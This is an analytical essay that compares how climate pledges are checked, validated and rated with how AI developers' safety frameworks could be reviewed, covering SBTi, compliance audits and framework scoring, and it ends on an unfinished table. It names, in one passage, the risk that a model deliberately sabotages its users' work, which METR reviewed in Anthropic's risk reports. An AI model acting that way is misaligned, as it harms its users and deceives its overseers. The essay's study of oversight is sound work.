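Small improvements on each criterion can also produce a large rise in the share of companies that meet all of them. If seven criteria were equally hard and independent, raising the share of companies that meet each one from about 68 to 73 per cent would raise the overall pass rate from 7 to 11 per cent. The increase in published plans between 2025 and 2026 would by itself raise the pass rate only from 7 to about 8 per cent, so companies probably improved on other criteria too.

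In practice, the criteria are correlated. A company with a large sustainability department is likely to publish both a plan and an annual report, for example. This overlap raises the share of companies that meet every criterion, but that share can never exceed the share that meets the hardest one. Straub and colleagues found that companies do relatively well on procedure, such as adopting a target formally and reporting each year, and worse on substance, including which emissions they count and how they will use credits. The low pass rate therefore reflects a few widespread gaps as well as a number of pledges with almost nothing in them. Because the pass rate does not distinguish a company that misses one criterion from one that misses them all, the number of criteria met is more useful for judging a particular pledge.

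### A checklist for AI safety frameworks

Criteria borrowed from climate pledges fit AI frameworks less closely than METR's list of common elements does, but they don't share that list's built-in bias towards the three earliest frameworks. The eight climate criteria become seven for AI because a capability threshold replaces both the target year and the interim target.

| Net-zero criterion | Counterpart for an AI safety framework | Fit |
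|---|---|---|
| Formal adoption | The company's leadership has adopted the framework as policy | Good |
| Target year and interim target | Stated capability thresholds trigger safeguards or a halt | Partial |
| Published plan | The framework names the safeguards before a model reaches the threshold | Good |
| Annual progress reports | The company reports at fixed intervals and with each major model | Good |
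| Defined use of carbon credits | The framework sets conditions on every exception | Poor |
| All greenhouse gases | The framework covers all severe risks | Poor |
| Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | The framework covers models in internal use as well as public ones | Good in principle, hard to check |

Formal adoption and named safeguards apply to AI safety frameworks almost unchanged. A developer that describes its safeguards in advance, as Anthropic does with its ASL-3 protections, cannot later declare that whatever it has in place is enough. Regular reports apply too, but AI changes a lot in a year, and a report published months after a model's release is too late to influence that release.

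A capability trigger is weaker than a fixed date. Halden can't delay 2035, and everyone will know when it comes. But the public learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold only when the developer tests it and announces the result, so a developer can postpone its own deadline by testing late or leniently. The criterion should therefore also require a framework to state how often the company will test and which results count as crossing the threshold. Because the testing schedule is the closest thing a framework has to a fixed date, Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month intervals mattered more than it might seem.

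Carbon credits have no real equivalent in AI safety. When Halden buys credits for 400,000 tonnes, people can argue about their quality, but it makes sense to subtract them from the company's emissions. An AI developer can't pay another company to be safe on its behalf. AI frameworks do raise the same underlying worry, that a company will find a way to call its promise kept without doing what it promised. A developer could do this through exemptions for trusted users, the right to withhold information, or the freedom to rewrite the policy. Each of these may be reasonable, but to meet the criterion, a framework would have to state who can grant an exception, on what grounds, and whether the public will learn of it.

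The criterion on severe risks is also harder to apply than it looks. Greenhouse gases form a short, agreed list, and scientists can convert them into a single unit based on how much they warm the planet. Severe risks from AI have no comparable list or common unit. A reviewer could check whether a framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. But a framework that covers all of these could still miss a danger nobody has thought of, so meeting this criterion means less than meeting the equivalent one for greenhouse gases.

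Internal use is the closest parallel to scope 3, since a company can leave out either one and still appear to have made a complete promise. A framework that applies only at release doesn't cover models that staff use before then, or models that the company never releases. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards during development, closes this gap on paper, but outsiders will find it hard to confirm that the company applies the rule because they may not know that a model exists.

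### The checklist applied to the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

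The companies signed publicly, so the Call meets the criterion on formal adoption. It fails on the trigger because it has neither a date nor a threshold. Testing and alerts help people discover a danger but don't contain it, so they don't count as safeguards named in advance. Alerts count as partial reporting at best, because a company that has had no serious incident, or hasn't noticed one, would have nothing to send. The words "where appropriate" allow exceptions without setting conditions for them. The last two criteria concern which risks and which models a limit covers, and the Call sets no limit. It meets one of the seven criteria, or one and a half on a generous reading.

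This is a harsh test for a joint declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own frameworks with thresholds and safeguards, and signing the Call does not weaken them. But a joint text can include thresholds and a promise to halt, as the Seoul commitments did, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to those. Two and a half years later, the three companies signed the Call, which requires less of them on the most important criterion. Google and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign the Call. The Call does go further on outside testing than the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised only to explain what part outsiders play, if any.

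### Do checklists reward paperwork?

A company can meet all eight criteria and still do very little. Halden could formally adopt a target for 2050, set an interim target of a 2 per cent cut by 2035, and publish a thin plan and a yearly report. It could cover all gases and scopes, and announce that it will buy credits from a named certifier for half of its emissions. That pledge would pass, while a rival that had already halved its emissions would fail if it had no published policy on credits.

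Hans and colleagues acknowledge that they record whether a pledge has each component, without judging whether an interim target is steep enough to lead to net zero by the final date. The procedural criteria also favour companies that already produce a lot of documents. Straub and colleagues attribute the good results on annual reporting partly to the sustainability reports that large companies were publishing anyway.

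The figures in those documents may also be flexible. According to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two. An AI developer could similarly satisfy its checklist by setting thresholds that no model will reach for years and naming safeguards it already has.

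Defenders of the criteria reply that they were only meant as a minimum. Hans and colleagues call the starting line "necessary but by no means sufficient". On this view, meeting the criteria proves little, but failing them is informative, because a company with no interim target has given outsiders nothing to hold it to for decades. The criteria also make companies easier to compare. Once Halden publishes its 2 per cent target, a journalist can print it next to a competitor's 50 per cent. The minimum can also be raised, as Race to Zero did in 2022 when it made coverage of all three scopes a condition of membership.

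The reply is convincing as long as nobody presents a pass as a mark of quality. It also allows reviewers to use judgement as well as a checklist. According to Race to Zero's *Interpretation Guide*, the experts who reviewed its partner networks treated their detailed guidance as "rules of thumb" for deliberating on each case. Net Zero Tracker's volunteers could hardly deliberate at length over 1,246 companies. With only about a dozen AI safety frameworks to read, reviewers have time to ask whether each threshold is low enough and each safeguard strong enough. Some already publish graded scores.

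The UN climate secretariat's *Net-zero Recognition Framework*, which entered full operation on 12 November 2026, recognises companies at different levels. A company starts with a public commitment and a transition plan, but to reach the higher levels it must demonstrate progress, achieve its interim targets and finally fulfil its pledge. The scheme is still unproven. During the pilot, companies such as H&M and adidas stated only which levels they were ready to document, and they have until the next UN climate summit, COP32, to provide the evidence. An AI version could reserve its higher levels for developers that can show what they did when a model crossed a threshold.

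## What does it mean when an outside body validates a pledge?

A company can ask an outside body to check its climate target rather than rely on its own word. The best-known such body is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which more than 11,000 companies have used to set targets, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. SBTi validates a target if it finds that the target meets SBTi's standard when the company sets it. For its first decade, SBTi's work largely ended at validation. Its older rules had no standard way to assess whether a company then made progress, according to SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026).

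Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* recounts that four organisations founded SBTi in 2015: CDP, which runs a global system for companies to disclose environmental data; the UN Global Compact, a United Nations programme for businesses; the World Resources Institute, a research organisation; and WWF, the conservation group. SBTi has no legal power over companies. They come to it because investors and customers value its approval. In a survey that SBTi ran among companies with validated targets, 95 per cent noticed a positive effect on their reputation and 80 per cent reported better relations with investors. Satisfied companies were probably more likely to answer, but the results still show the benefits companies see in validation.

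### What SBTi checks

Halden Appliances would apply through an online portal. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2025) sets out the steps for Japanese applicants. Halden would choose a service, enter its baseline emissions for each scope, and enter its targets. It would then answer questions about how it plans to meet and report on those targets, upload any supporting documents, pay, and accept the terms.

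SBTi checks that the application is complete, then compares the target with its criteria. This takes 30 to 60 business days if the company answers queries within two days. SBTi's staff do not choose a method for the company or help it calculate its emissions. If they approve the target, SBTi publishes it on a dashboard in wording agreed with the company. If they reject it, they send the company private feedback and encourage it to try again, so the public cannot see how many attempts a company needed.

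Many of the criteria concern how much of a company's emissions a target covers and how steeply it requires them to fall. Under the rules that SBTi is now replacing, a company whose scope 3 emissions exceed 40 per cent of its total needs a target for them. Its near-term target must cover at least 67 per cent of scope 3, and its long-term target 90 per cent. Halden, with 1.9 million tonnes of scope 3 emissions, could leave 627,000 tonnes out of its near-term target and still pass. That is six times the combined emissions from its factories, lorries and electricity. SBTi came to regard the 67 per cent rule as arbitrary, because it often led companies to choose the emissions that were easiest to cut. The new rule covers every category that makes up at least 5 per cent of a company's scope 3 emissions, with some exceptions.

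Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), the company and any auditor it hires are responsible for the accuracy of the data, and neither SBTi nor the validator independently verifies the figures. If Halden mistakenly left a large steel supplier out of its inventory, SBTi could approve a target based on the wrong total.

### The applicant pays

Companies pay to have their targets checked. In 2024 the standard fee was 9,500 dollars for either a near-term or a net-zero target and 14,500 dollars for both, according to SBTi's *SME Terms and Conditions*. Small companies pay much less. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *中小企業向けSBT* (2026) lists 2,500 or 3,500 dollars for both, depending on revenue.

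These sums are trivial for a large manufacturer, and SBTi invoices the company once it has signed the contract, so SBTi has little to gain from approving any one bad target. But SBTi has an incentive to keep the standard as a whole lenient, because stricter rules will mean fewer applicants and less income from fees.

This is a good reason to separate the people who write the rules from those who apply them and collect the money. The law firm Thommessen's *Science Based Target initiative (SBTi)* explains that SBTi became a British charity in 2023 and set up a subsidiary to validate targets. SBTi's *Validation services* describes the subsidiary, SBTi Services, as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. The separation makes it harder for someone drafting a rule to help a particular applicant. It does much less to weaken the incentive to keep the rules easy,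 because the charity wholly owns the subsidiary.

SBTi (2026) announced in July that SBTi Services would also sell companies an assessment of how ready they are for the new standard. SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service* lists a price of $4,200 for large companies, and its own validation team carries out the assessments. A company can now pay SBTi Services to learn where its target falls short and later pay it again to judge the corrected version. Many applicants will submit better targets as a result, but a validator that has told a paying client what to fix will find it awkward to fail that client.

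### Two disputes in 2024

For years a company could gain recognition from SBTi before it had a target, by signing a commitment to submit one, usually within 24 months. SBTi then listed the company on its dashboard. In January 2023 SBTi began to mark a commitment as "removed" if it expired with no target awaiting validation. In March 2024 it applied the rule to 239 companies that had promised net-zero targets during a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. These three still had validated near-term targets, so a removal did not mean a company had abandoned climate policy. But more than a fifth of the roughly 1,000 companies in the campaign had received publicity for joining and then missed the deadline.

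SBTi could enforce this deadline with little effort because it only had to check whether a company had submitted a target, not judge the target's quality. The Seoul commitments on AI set an equally clear deadline, but nobody was responsible for removing the companies that missed it.

SBTi has since moved away from early promises. The first draft of its new standard would have required a company to commit publicly to net zero before validation, and 86 per cent of respondents to a later consultation supported disclosing such an ambition. SBTi's lawyers warned that a company that made the statement without a plan could face claims of greenwashing, or misleading people about its environmental record. SBTi dropped the public statement and now requires board approval instead. This may give managers a firmer mandate, but outsiders learn less about companies that intend to set a target and never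 do.

The other dispute concerned carbon credits. In April 2024 SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. That could have let Halden, with 95 per cent of its emissions in scope 3, plan to buy credits instead of changing its products and suppliers. Staff protested that the trustees had bypassed SBTi's procedure for changing a standard, and called for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, to resign. The trustees then clarified that the existing standard had not changed. Amaral announced his departure in July, citing personal reasons.

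At the end of that month SBTi published a synthesis of the evidence it had received on credits and the findings of an independent review of the academic literature. SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* lists both. The new standard still bans companies from counting offsets towards a target, but it gives them more room to use other certificates. For example, Halden could buy a certificate for low-carbon steel made for somebody else if it had no practical way to get such steel from its own suppliers. It would have to report the purchase separately from cuts in its own emissions. SBTi has not yet decided how far such purchases will count when it assesses a company's progress.

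The dispute exposed a weakness in how SBTi was run. Thousands of companies had planned around its rules, and its trustees appeared ready to change the most expensive one simply by announcing it. An independent technical council had to approve Version 2.0 before the trustees adopted it. Industry still submitted 75 per cent of the responses in both rounds of consultation, while civil society submitted 10 per cent or less.

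### Best efforts

SBTi published Version 2.0 on 11 June 2026. Companies can submit targets under it from early 2027 and will have to use it from February 2028. In the foreword, SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, says the organisation has learned over ten years that delivering on a commitment is harder than making one.

Under Version 2.0 of SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard, companies set targets for five years at a time. A long-term net-zero target is optional, so a company can pass the standard without one. Companies could already have near-term targets validated alone, under separate criteria that SBTi says Version 2.0 also replaces. The new version still requires a plan that sketches a path to net zero. SBTi checks that the plan exists and contains the required elements, but doesn't judge whether it would work.

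Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. They are expected to use every means within their control, report any obstacles and explain how they are addressing them. A company that does so can miss its target and remain in the scheme. According to the questions and answers that accompany the standard, the same approach already applies to targets set under the old rules, many of which fall due in 2030.

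SBTi has a reasonable case for not expelling every company that misses a target. Halden can electrify its ovens, but it can't make a power company close a coal plant or a steelmaker build a new furnace. If SBTi expelled companies for misses they couldn't prevent, companies would either set targets they were sure to meet or not take part.

At the end of each cycle, the company now faces a new assessment. Halden would compare its emissions at the start and end of the five years, scope by scope, and report any barriers. An independent auditor would then check the data and calculations to at least "limited assurance", which means the auditor has found no sign of serious error after less work than a full audit requires. Finally, the validator would check whether Halden had met the criteria, and the main results would go on the public dashboard.

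SBTi makes the audit compulsory only for companies it calls Category A. These include any company with a turnover of at least 450 million euros or at least 1,000 employees, and many medium-sized companies in rich countries. Halden would qualify in a rich country on its emissions alone, since its scope 1 and 2 emissions are ten times the 10,000-tonne threshold. SBTi decided to exempt smaller companies after hearing that audits would be expensive and qualified auditors hard to find.

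A company that falls behind must make steeper cuts in the next cycle. This brings it back to the same end point but doesn't make up for the extra emissions in the meantime, and the climate responds to total emissions. Suppose Halden plans to reduce its scope 1 emissions in a straight line from 40,000 tonnes in 2025 to 2,000 in 2050, a cut of 1,520 tonnes each year. Its target for 2030 is therefore 32,400 tonnes. If it achieves no cuts by then, it must cut 1,900 tonnes in each of the next twenty years to reach 2,000 tonnes on time. It will then have emitted 620,000 tonnes over the whole period instead of 525,000. The difference of 95,000 tonnes is more than two years of its present scope 1 emissions.

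SBTi's first draft offered a method that would have kept a company within a fixed carbon budget by adjusting its target for past emissions. Respondents preferred the straight-line method by 47 per cent to 31, mostly because the budget method was complicated and needed data that some companies lacked.

Other safeguards became weaker during drafting. SBTi replaced the word "performance" with "progress" throughout, partly because lawyers and others advised that "performance" could imply a definitive judgement. The second consultation draft explored spot checks, but the final version defines only two assessments, one when a company sets its target and one at the end of the cycle. The same draft would have reserved special recognition for companies that achieved at least 90 per cent of their targets, but SBTi changed this threshold to "substantial progress". SBTi intends to set a minimum level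 of progress that companies must reach before they can validate new targets, but it has not yet published that minimum.

The larger difficulty is that best efforts are harder to observe than emissions. An auditor can confirm that Halden emitted 40,000 tonnes in 2030. To check whether Halden did everything in its power to emit less, the auditor would have to examine the investments its board turned down and the contracts it chose not to sign. The compulsory audit covers data and calculations, while the company itself describes the barriers it faced. Version 2.0 therefore makes a company's standing depend partly on conduct that outsiders still can't see.

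### Shein and H&M

NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, published the most pointed criticism. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) consider the standard mature and note that SBTi will now track progress for the first time. But they object that companies have so many ways to set and meet a target that outsiders can no longer learn much from a validation about how ambitious the target is.

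Hans and Mooldijk give an example from the fashion industry. Under the old rules, SBTi validated targets from both H&M and Shein, the ultra-fast fashion company, as consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. H&M aims to cut its emissions by 56 per cent by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain, and it has published details of the energy its suppliers use. Shein has committed to renewable energy only in its own operations, although its value chain accounts for 95 per cent of its emissions. Hans and Mooldijk estimate that Shein could meet its 2030 target and still emit more than twice as much as in 2021.

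A target for cutting emissions can allow such an increase if the company grew fast before its baseline year. Version 2.0 still allows this. It requires every company to use its latest data as the baseline, so Halden could no longer make its cuts look larger by choosing 2019, when it emitted more. But a company that has just doubled its emissions would measure its cuts from the higher level.

Hans and Mooldijk also object to a clause that lets some companies leave emissions from the use of their products out of their near-term targets. This could matter a great deal to Halden, since most of its emissions come from households running its machines. SBTi describes the clause as a tightly bound exception. Halden would have to show that none of the standard options could reasonably apply, and then either cover an equal amount of emissions elsewhere or publish a plan with milestones. It would still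 have to commit to cutting these emissions to a minimum by 2050. The clause is narrower than the criticism suggests, but the validator decides how narrowly to apply it, and the public doesn't normally see the validator's reasoning.

SBTi defends the flexibility by arguing that companies control different things. A steelmaker replaces a furnace once every few decades, so its emissions fall in steps, while a retailer has thousands of suppliers and can switch them gradually. A single formula would make their targets easy to compare but would suit at least one of them badly. WWF welcomed the new version, but it co-founded SBTi and is still a partner, so it is not a neutral judge.

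Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly because they want validation to serve different purposes. SBTi wants as many companies as possible to start and keep going, so it needs rules that most can follow. Hans and Mooldijk want buyers and investors to be able to recognise the best companies, which requires a test that most would fail. Because a single pass mark can't serve both purposes, Hans and Mooldijk suggest an additional validation for good practice, such as an SBTi "Gold".

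Companies that pay for climate projects beyond their own targets can already earn a status of Engaged, Advanced or Leadership from SBTi. Halden would reach the lowest level by covering 1 per cent of its emissions, or 20,000 tonnes a year. For the highest level, it would have to budget 80 dollars for every tonne it emits, or 160 million dollars a year at its current emissions. SBTi is evidently willing to rank companies in public, but it ranks them on these optional payments and not on the quality of their targets.

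### Compliance and adequacy

An outside body can check whether a company follows its own policy (compliance) or whether that policy would be enough if the company followed it (adequacy). Halden could comply perfectly with a target of a 2 per cent cut by 2035, but that target would still be far from adequate.

SBTi at first assessed only whether a company's target was adequate, by comparing it with a scientific pathway. It left others to check whether the company met the target. SBTi added compliance to its procedures only in Version 2.0, and even then a company can satisfy the rules without meeting its target.

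The most detailed proposal for AI, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI developers should invite an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It leaves the question of whether those frameworks are adequate to a different kind of review.

This order makes sense for AI. Climate scientists can estimate how fast global emissions must fall, and SBTi can turn that estimate into an emissions pathway. There is no agreed method for turning a model's score on a biology test into the probability of an attack, so reviewers would disagree about whether a capability threshold is low enough. They could agree much more easily on whether a developer ran its tests on the promised date.

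The drawback is that the developer writes the rules it is judged by, so a compliance review protects the public from a company that ignores its policy but not from one that weakens the policy first. When Anthropic completed its evaluations three days late, a compliance review would have recorded a failure. After Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, it could have done half as much testing and the same reviewer would have recorded full compliance.

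### How a compliance review would work

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience checking whether companies follow rules and handling confidential information, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the opposite strengths. The researchers therefore favour having an accounting firm lead the review, with AI specialists working under it. They are unsure whether the accounting firms would want the work, since the market is small and a mistake could damage their reputations.

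The reviewer's access largely determines how much the review is worth. At the lowest level, the reviewer reads public documents, organisation charts and board minutes, which show how the company says it is organised. At the next level, the reviewer also reads internal reports and descriptions of procedures, which show whether a process for testing models exists. To learn whether staff follow that process, the reviewer needs to interview them, read their messages or watch them work. The highest level of access includes test results, system logs and the models.

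The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something measurable. A developer might promise that its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to use, will remain accurate after release, but that is too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues divide it into smaller controls that the company either has or lacks, such as having two named employees monitor the safety case and having the team review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer can then test a random sample of these controls.

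They describe three levels of ambition and let companies mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI testing organisation | An accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
| Access | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, logs, test results and models |
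| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| If the company has broken its framework | It carries on | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the first two levels now. The minimalist version would be a very weak check. An accounting firm would read some high-level documents at a time the company chose, and the company could announce the review without publishing the result. With SBTi's validation, for all its gaps, the public at least learns that a target passed. The more ambitious version would be a real advance, because the company would have to publish an overall result and stop certain work if it fell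 short.

The researchers don't give a price for a review. Reviewers usually charge by the hour, and the company's managers, lawyers and engineers also have to spend time on the review. Some of these costs don't depend on the company's size, so a small developer might not be able to afford a review. Reviews also create a security risk, since reviewers may learn how a company protects its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend dedicated reading rooms, records of every file a reviewer opens, and vetting reviewers in a similar way to new employees.

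The evidence on whether such reviews would work comes from other industries. Some studies found that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Others found that employees stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from the company's success. If an AI developer's staff own shares, a review that delays a major release could cost them a lot of money. A reviewer who relies mainly on interviews is therefore likely to miss problems, which is a strong reason to give reviewers access to logs and test results.

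### Reviews of AI developers so far

By May 2025 two companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. Other outside checks, done or promised, were narrower. Anthropic held a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Such checks can show that model weights are well guarded, but not that the company tests its models on time or stops when its framework requires it to.

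The best-known public reviews since then cover Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. In October 2025 METR published a review of a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine its users' work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. In 2026 it reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Both reviews were closer to adequacy than to compliance, because METR judged whether an argument held up rather than whether Anthropic had followed its policy.

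Anthropic chose the reviewer in both cases. METR is a non-profit that does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though some companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies' cooperation, because it can review only what a developer agrees to show it, and a developer that disliked one review could decline the next.

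METR offers companies example frameworks, and its researchers helped write the proposal for compliance reviews. Some overlap between these roles is unavoidable because so few people understand both AI risk and auditing, but it resembles the position of SBTi Services, which advises companies on a standard and then judges them by it.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite provided for outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. This would give the reviewers better access than SBTi's validators have ever had. However, Anthropic still sets the conditions for a review and can change them.

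### What an AI validator would need

SBTi took about ten years to add a check on what companies do after validation. Because the new targets run for five years, the first full assessments under Version 2.0 will not happen until the early 2030s. An AI validator could not wait that long, since a developer can rewrite its framework several times in five years. It would need to check conduct from the start, and when the framework matters most: when a model may have crossed a threshold, before a release, and after a serious incident. A yearly review could easily come after the decisions it was meant to examine. Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews tied to such events but propose a yearly schedule even at their most ambitious level, partly because companies would resist anything that might delay a release.

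A reviewer with access to those decisions could also answer questions that outsiders can't. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, nobody outside the company could tell whether its framework was the cause, but a reviewer who had read the internal messages probably could have.

Payment can also bias a reviewer, and a field experiment suggests a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a separate body could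 choose the reviewer. However, the law required the Gujarat audits, so a factory that disliked its auditor couldn't withdraw. A voluntary scheme would need developers to commit for several years at a time, and would have to announce publicly when one left.

The reviewer should also be barred from selling advice to the companies it judges. This would be harder in AI than in accounting, because a ban covering all past contact with developers would exclude most experts. A workable rule might bar people from reviewing frameworks they helped write.

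The validator should give one grade for compliance and another for adequacy. For compliance, it could use a five-level scale that Homewood and colleagues describe, although they think the scale probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company would have to define several levels instead of one. The levels run from a process that staff improvise to one that they follow consistently, measure and improve. A developer that promised to forecast when its models would reach a capability threshold would be at the bottom if it made hardly any forecasts, and near the top if it tracked their accuracy. Reviewers would disagree more often about adequacy, so they should publish their reasons. A developer that followed a weak framework exactly would score well on compliance and badly on adequacy, and its customers could see both grades.

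## Do public ratings of pledge quality work?

SBTi validated the targets of both Shein and H&M under its pass-or-fail test, so an investor who looked them up would have found the same result for two very different plans. A quality rating can show which company has the better pledge, because it gives each pledge a grade or a percentage. The raters also choose which companies to grade, so a company can't avoid a bad result by declining to apply.

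Grades can give partial credit to a pledge that would fail a checklist. Suppose Halden Appliances publishes a detailed plan and excellent annual reports but leaves its customers' emissions out of its target. It would fail any checklist that requires all three scopes. A rater with five equally weighted criteria might give it 90 per cent on four and nothing on the fifth, for a total of 72 per cent. This credits Halden's real work on its plan, but it also lets good paperwork make up for ignoring most of the company's emissions. Raters must also decide how much each criterion is worth and what deserves half marks, and they may disagree.

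### The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor

NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch publish one of the most detailed ratings of climate pledges, the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor. Hans and Mooldijk, who criticised SBTi's new standard, lead the Monitor with Thomas Day. According to NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026), the team assessed 55 large companies in 15 sectors in four editions, starting in 2022. The researchers piece together each company's strategy from its sustainability reports, press releases and disclosures to CDP.

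Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) grades companies' transparency separately from their integrity. Transparency is the extent to which a company publishes what outsiders need to understand its approach, and integrity is the quality of that approach. A company with a weak plan can therefore still score well on transparency. The grades cover how a company tracks its emissions, what targets it sets, how it cuts its own emissions, and what it does about the emissions that remain.

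The researchers also work out what a headline target means for a company's total emissions. Suppose Halden had promised to be "carbon neutral by 2035". According to the small print, the promise covers only scopes 1 and 2, which make up 100,000 of its 2 million tonnes, and Halden will buy credits for half of those. It has therefore promised to cut 50,000 tonnes, or 2.5 per cent of its emissions. The researchers also restate targets against a common baseline year, so companies gain nothing by choosing a flattering one.

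These corrections make a large difference. In the first edition, the researchers found that net-zero and similar pledges amounted to an average emissions cut of about 40 per cent. In the third edition, they compared companies' 2030 targets with the 43 per cent cut needed to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and Trellis reported that the targets still fell far short.

The grades have been low throughout, and no company has ever received an overall grade of "high". Carbone 4 (2023), a French climate consultancy, noted that 15 of the 24 companies in the second edition had strategies of weak or very weak integrity. The latest edition, NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (July 2025), covers 20 companies that make cars, fast fashion, food and technology, none of which reached "reasonable" or "high" integrity.

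In that edition the researchers also concluded that emissions targets are no longer enough to judge a company by, because incomplete disclosure and flexible accounting can hide what a target means. They now also look for commitments to specific business changes. Apple, for example, has committed to 100 per cent renewable electricity across its value chain by 2030, and NewClimate Institute points to Stellantis and GM, which set targets to sell only electric vehicles in key markets. Outsiders can check electric vehicle sales more easily than a scope 3 total.

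The Monitor has several weaknesses. The team updates its method every year and grades a changing set of 20 to 25 companies, so a difference between two editions is weak evidence of whether companies improved. The overall grades also cluster at the bottom. Day and his colleagues wanted to distinguish real leaders from companies with empty claims, but when no company reaches "reasonable", readers have to look for the leaders in the details. The raters are also not neutral about policy. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) presents the results as a reason for governments to regulate companies more strictly.

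### Six raters, one company

Specialist firms have long sold investors competing scores for how well companies handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the scores that six of these firms gave to the same companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation above 0.9.

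A correlation of 0.54 means that one rater's scores account for less than a third of the variation in another's, so a company near the top of one list can easily be in the middle of another. The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. This is discouraging for AI because safety frameworks consist largely of governance measures, such as procedures and responsibilities.

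Berg and his co-authors traced the disagreement to three causes. Raters may differ in scope, as when one counts Halden's lobbying and another ignores it. They may differ in measurement, as when both grade Halden's treatment of its workers but one uses staff turnover and the other uses lawsuits. Or they may agree on the facts but weight them differently. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weights for 6 per cent.

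Because measurement is the main cause of the disagreement, raters could not resolve it by publishing their data and letting each investor choose how much weight to give emissions or workers. Investors who chose identical weights would still get different answers depending on whose data they used. The researchers also found signs of a halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of a company overall gives it better marks on individual topics.

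More disclosure doesn't necessarily make ratings more consistent. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Credit raters have an advantage because they all try to predict the same event, a default, and can later see who was right. People who rate climate pledges have to wait decades to see whether companies meet them. For AI safety frameworks, the equivalent event would be the kind of disaster the frameworks are meant to prevent.

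### Sixty-five criteria for AI frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI safety frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention a practice, 25 if it partly addresses the practice with few details, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if nothing is missing. A firm commitment scores higher than a discretionary one. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a developer can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

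Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance each count for a quarter of the total, but the criteria within them have unequal weights. Future of Life Institute (2025) printed an earlier set of SaferAI's scores with the weights. In that set, how well a framework covered the risks known from research made up half of a topic worth 40 per cent of risk identification, or 5 per cent of the final score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

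Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The researchers expected low scores because they took their criteria from much older industries. To find out what AI companies could manage now, they calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights.

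Four of the governance criteria show how this works. The averages here give all four equal weight, for simplicity.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
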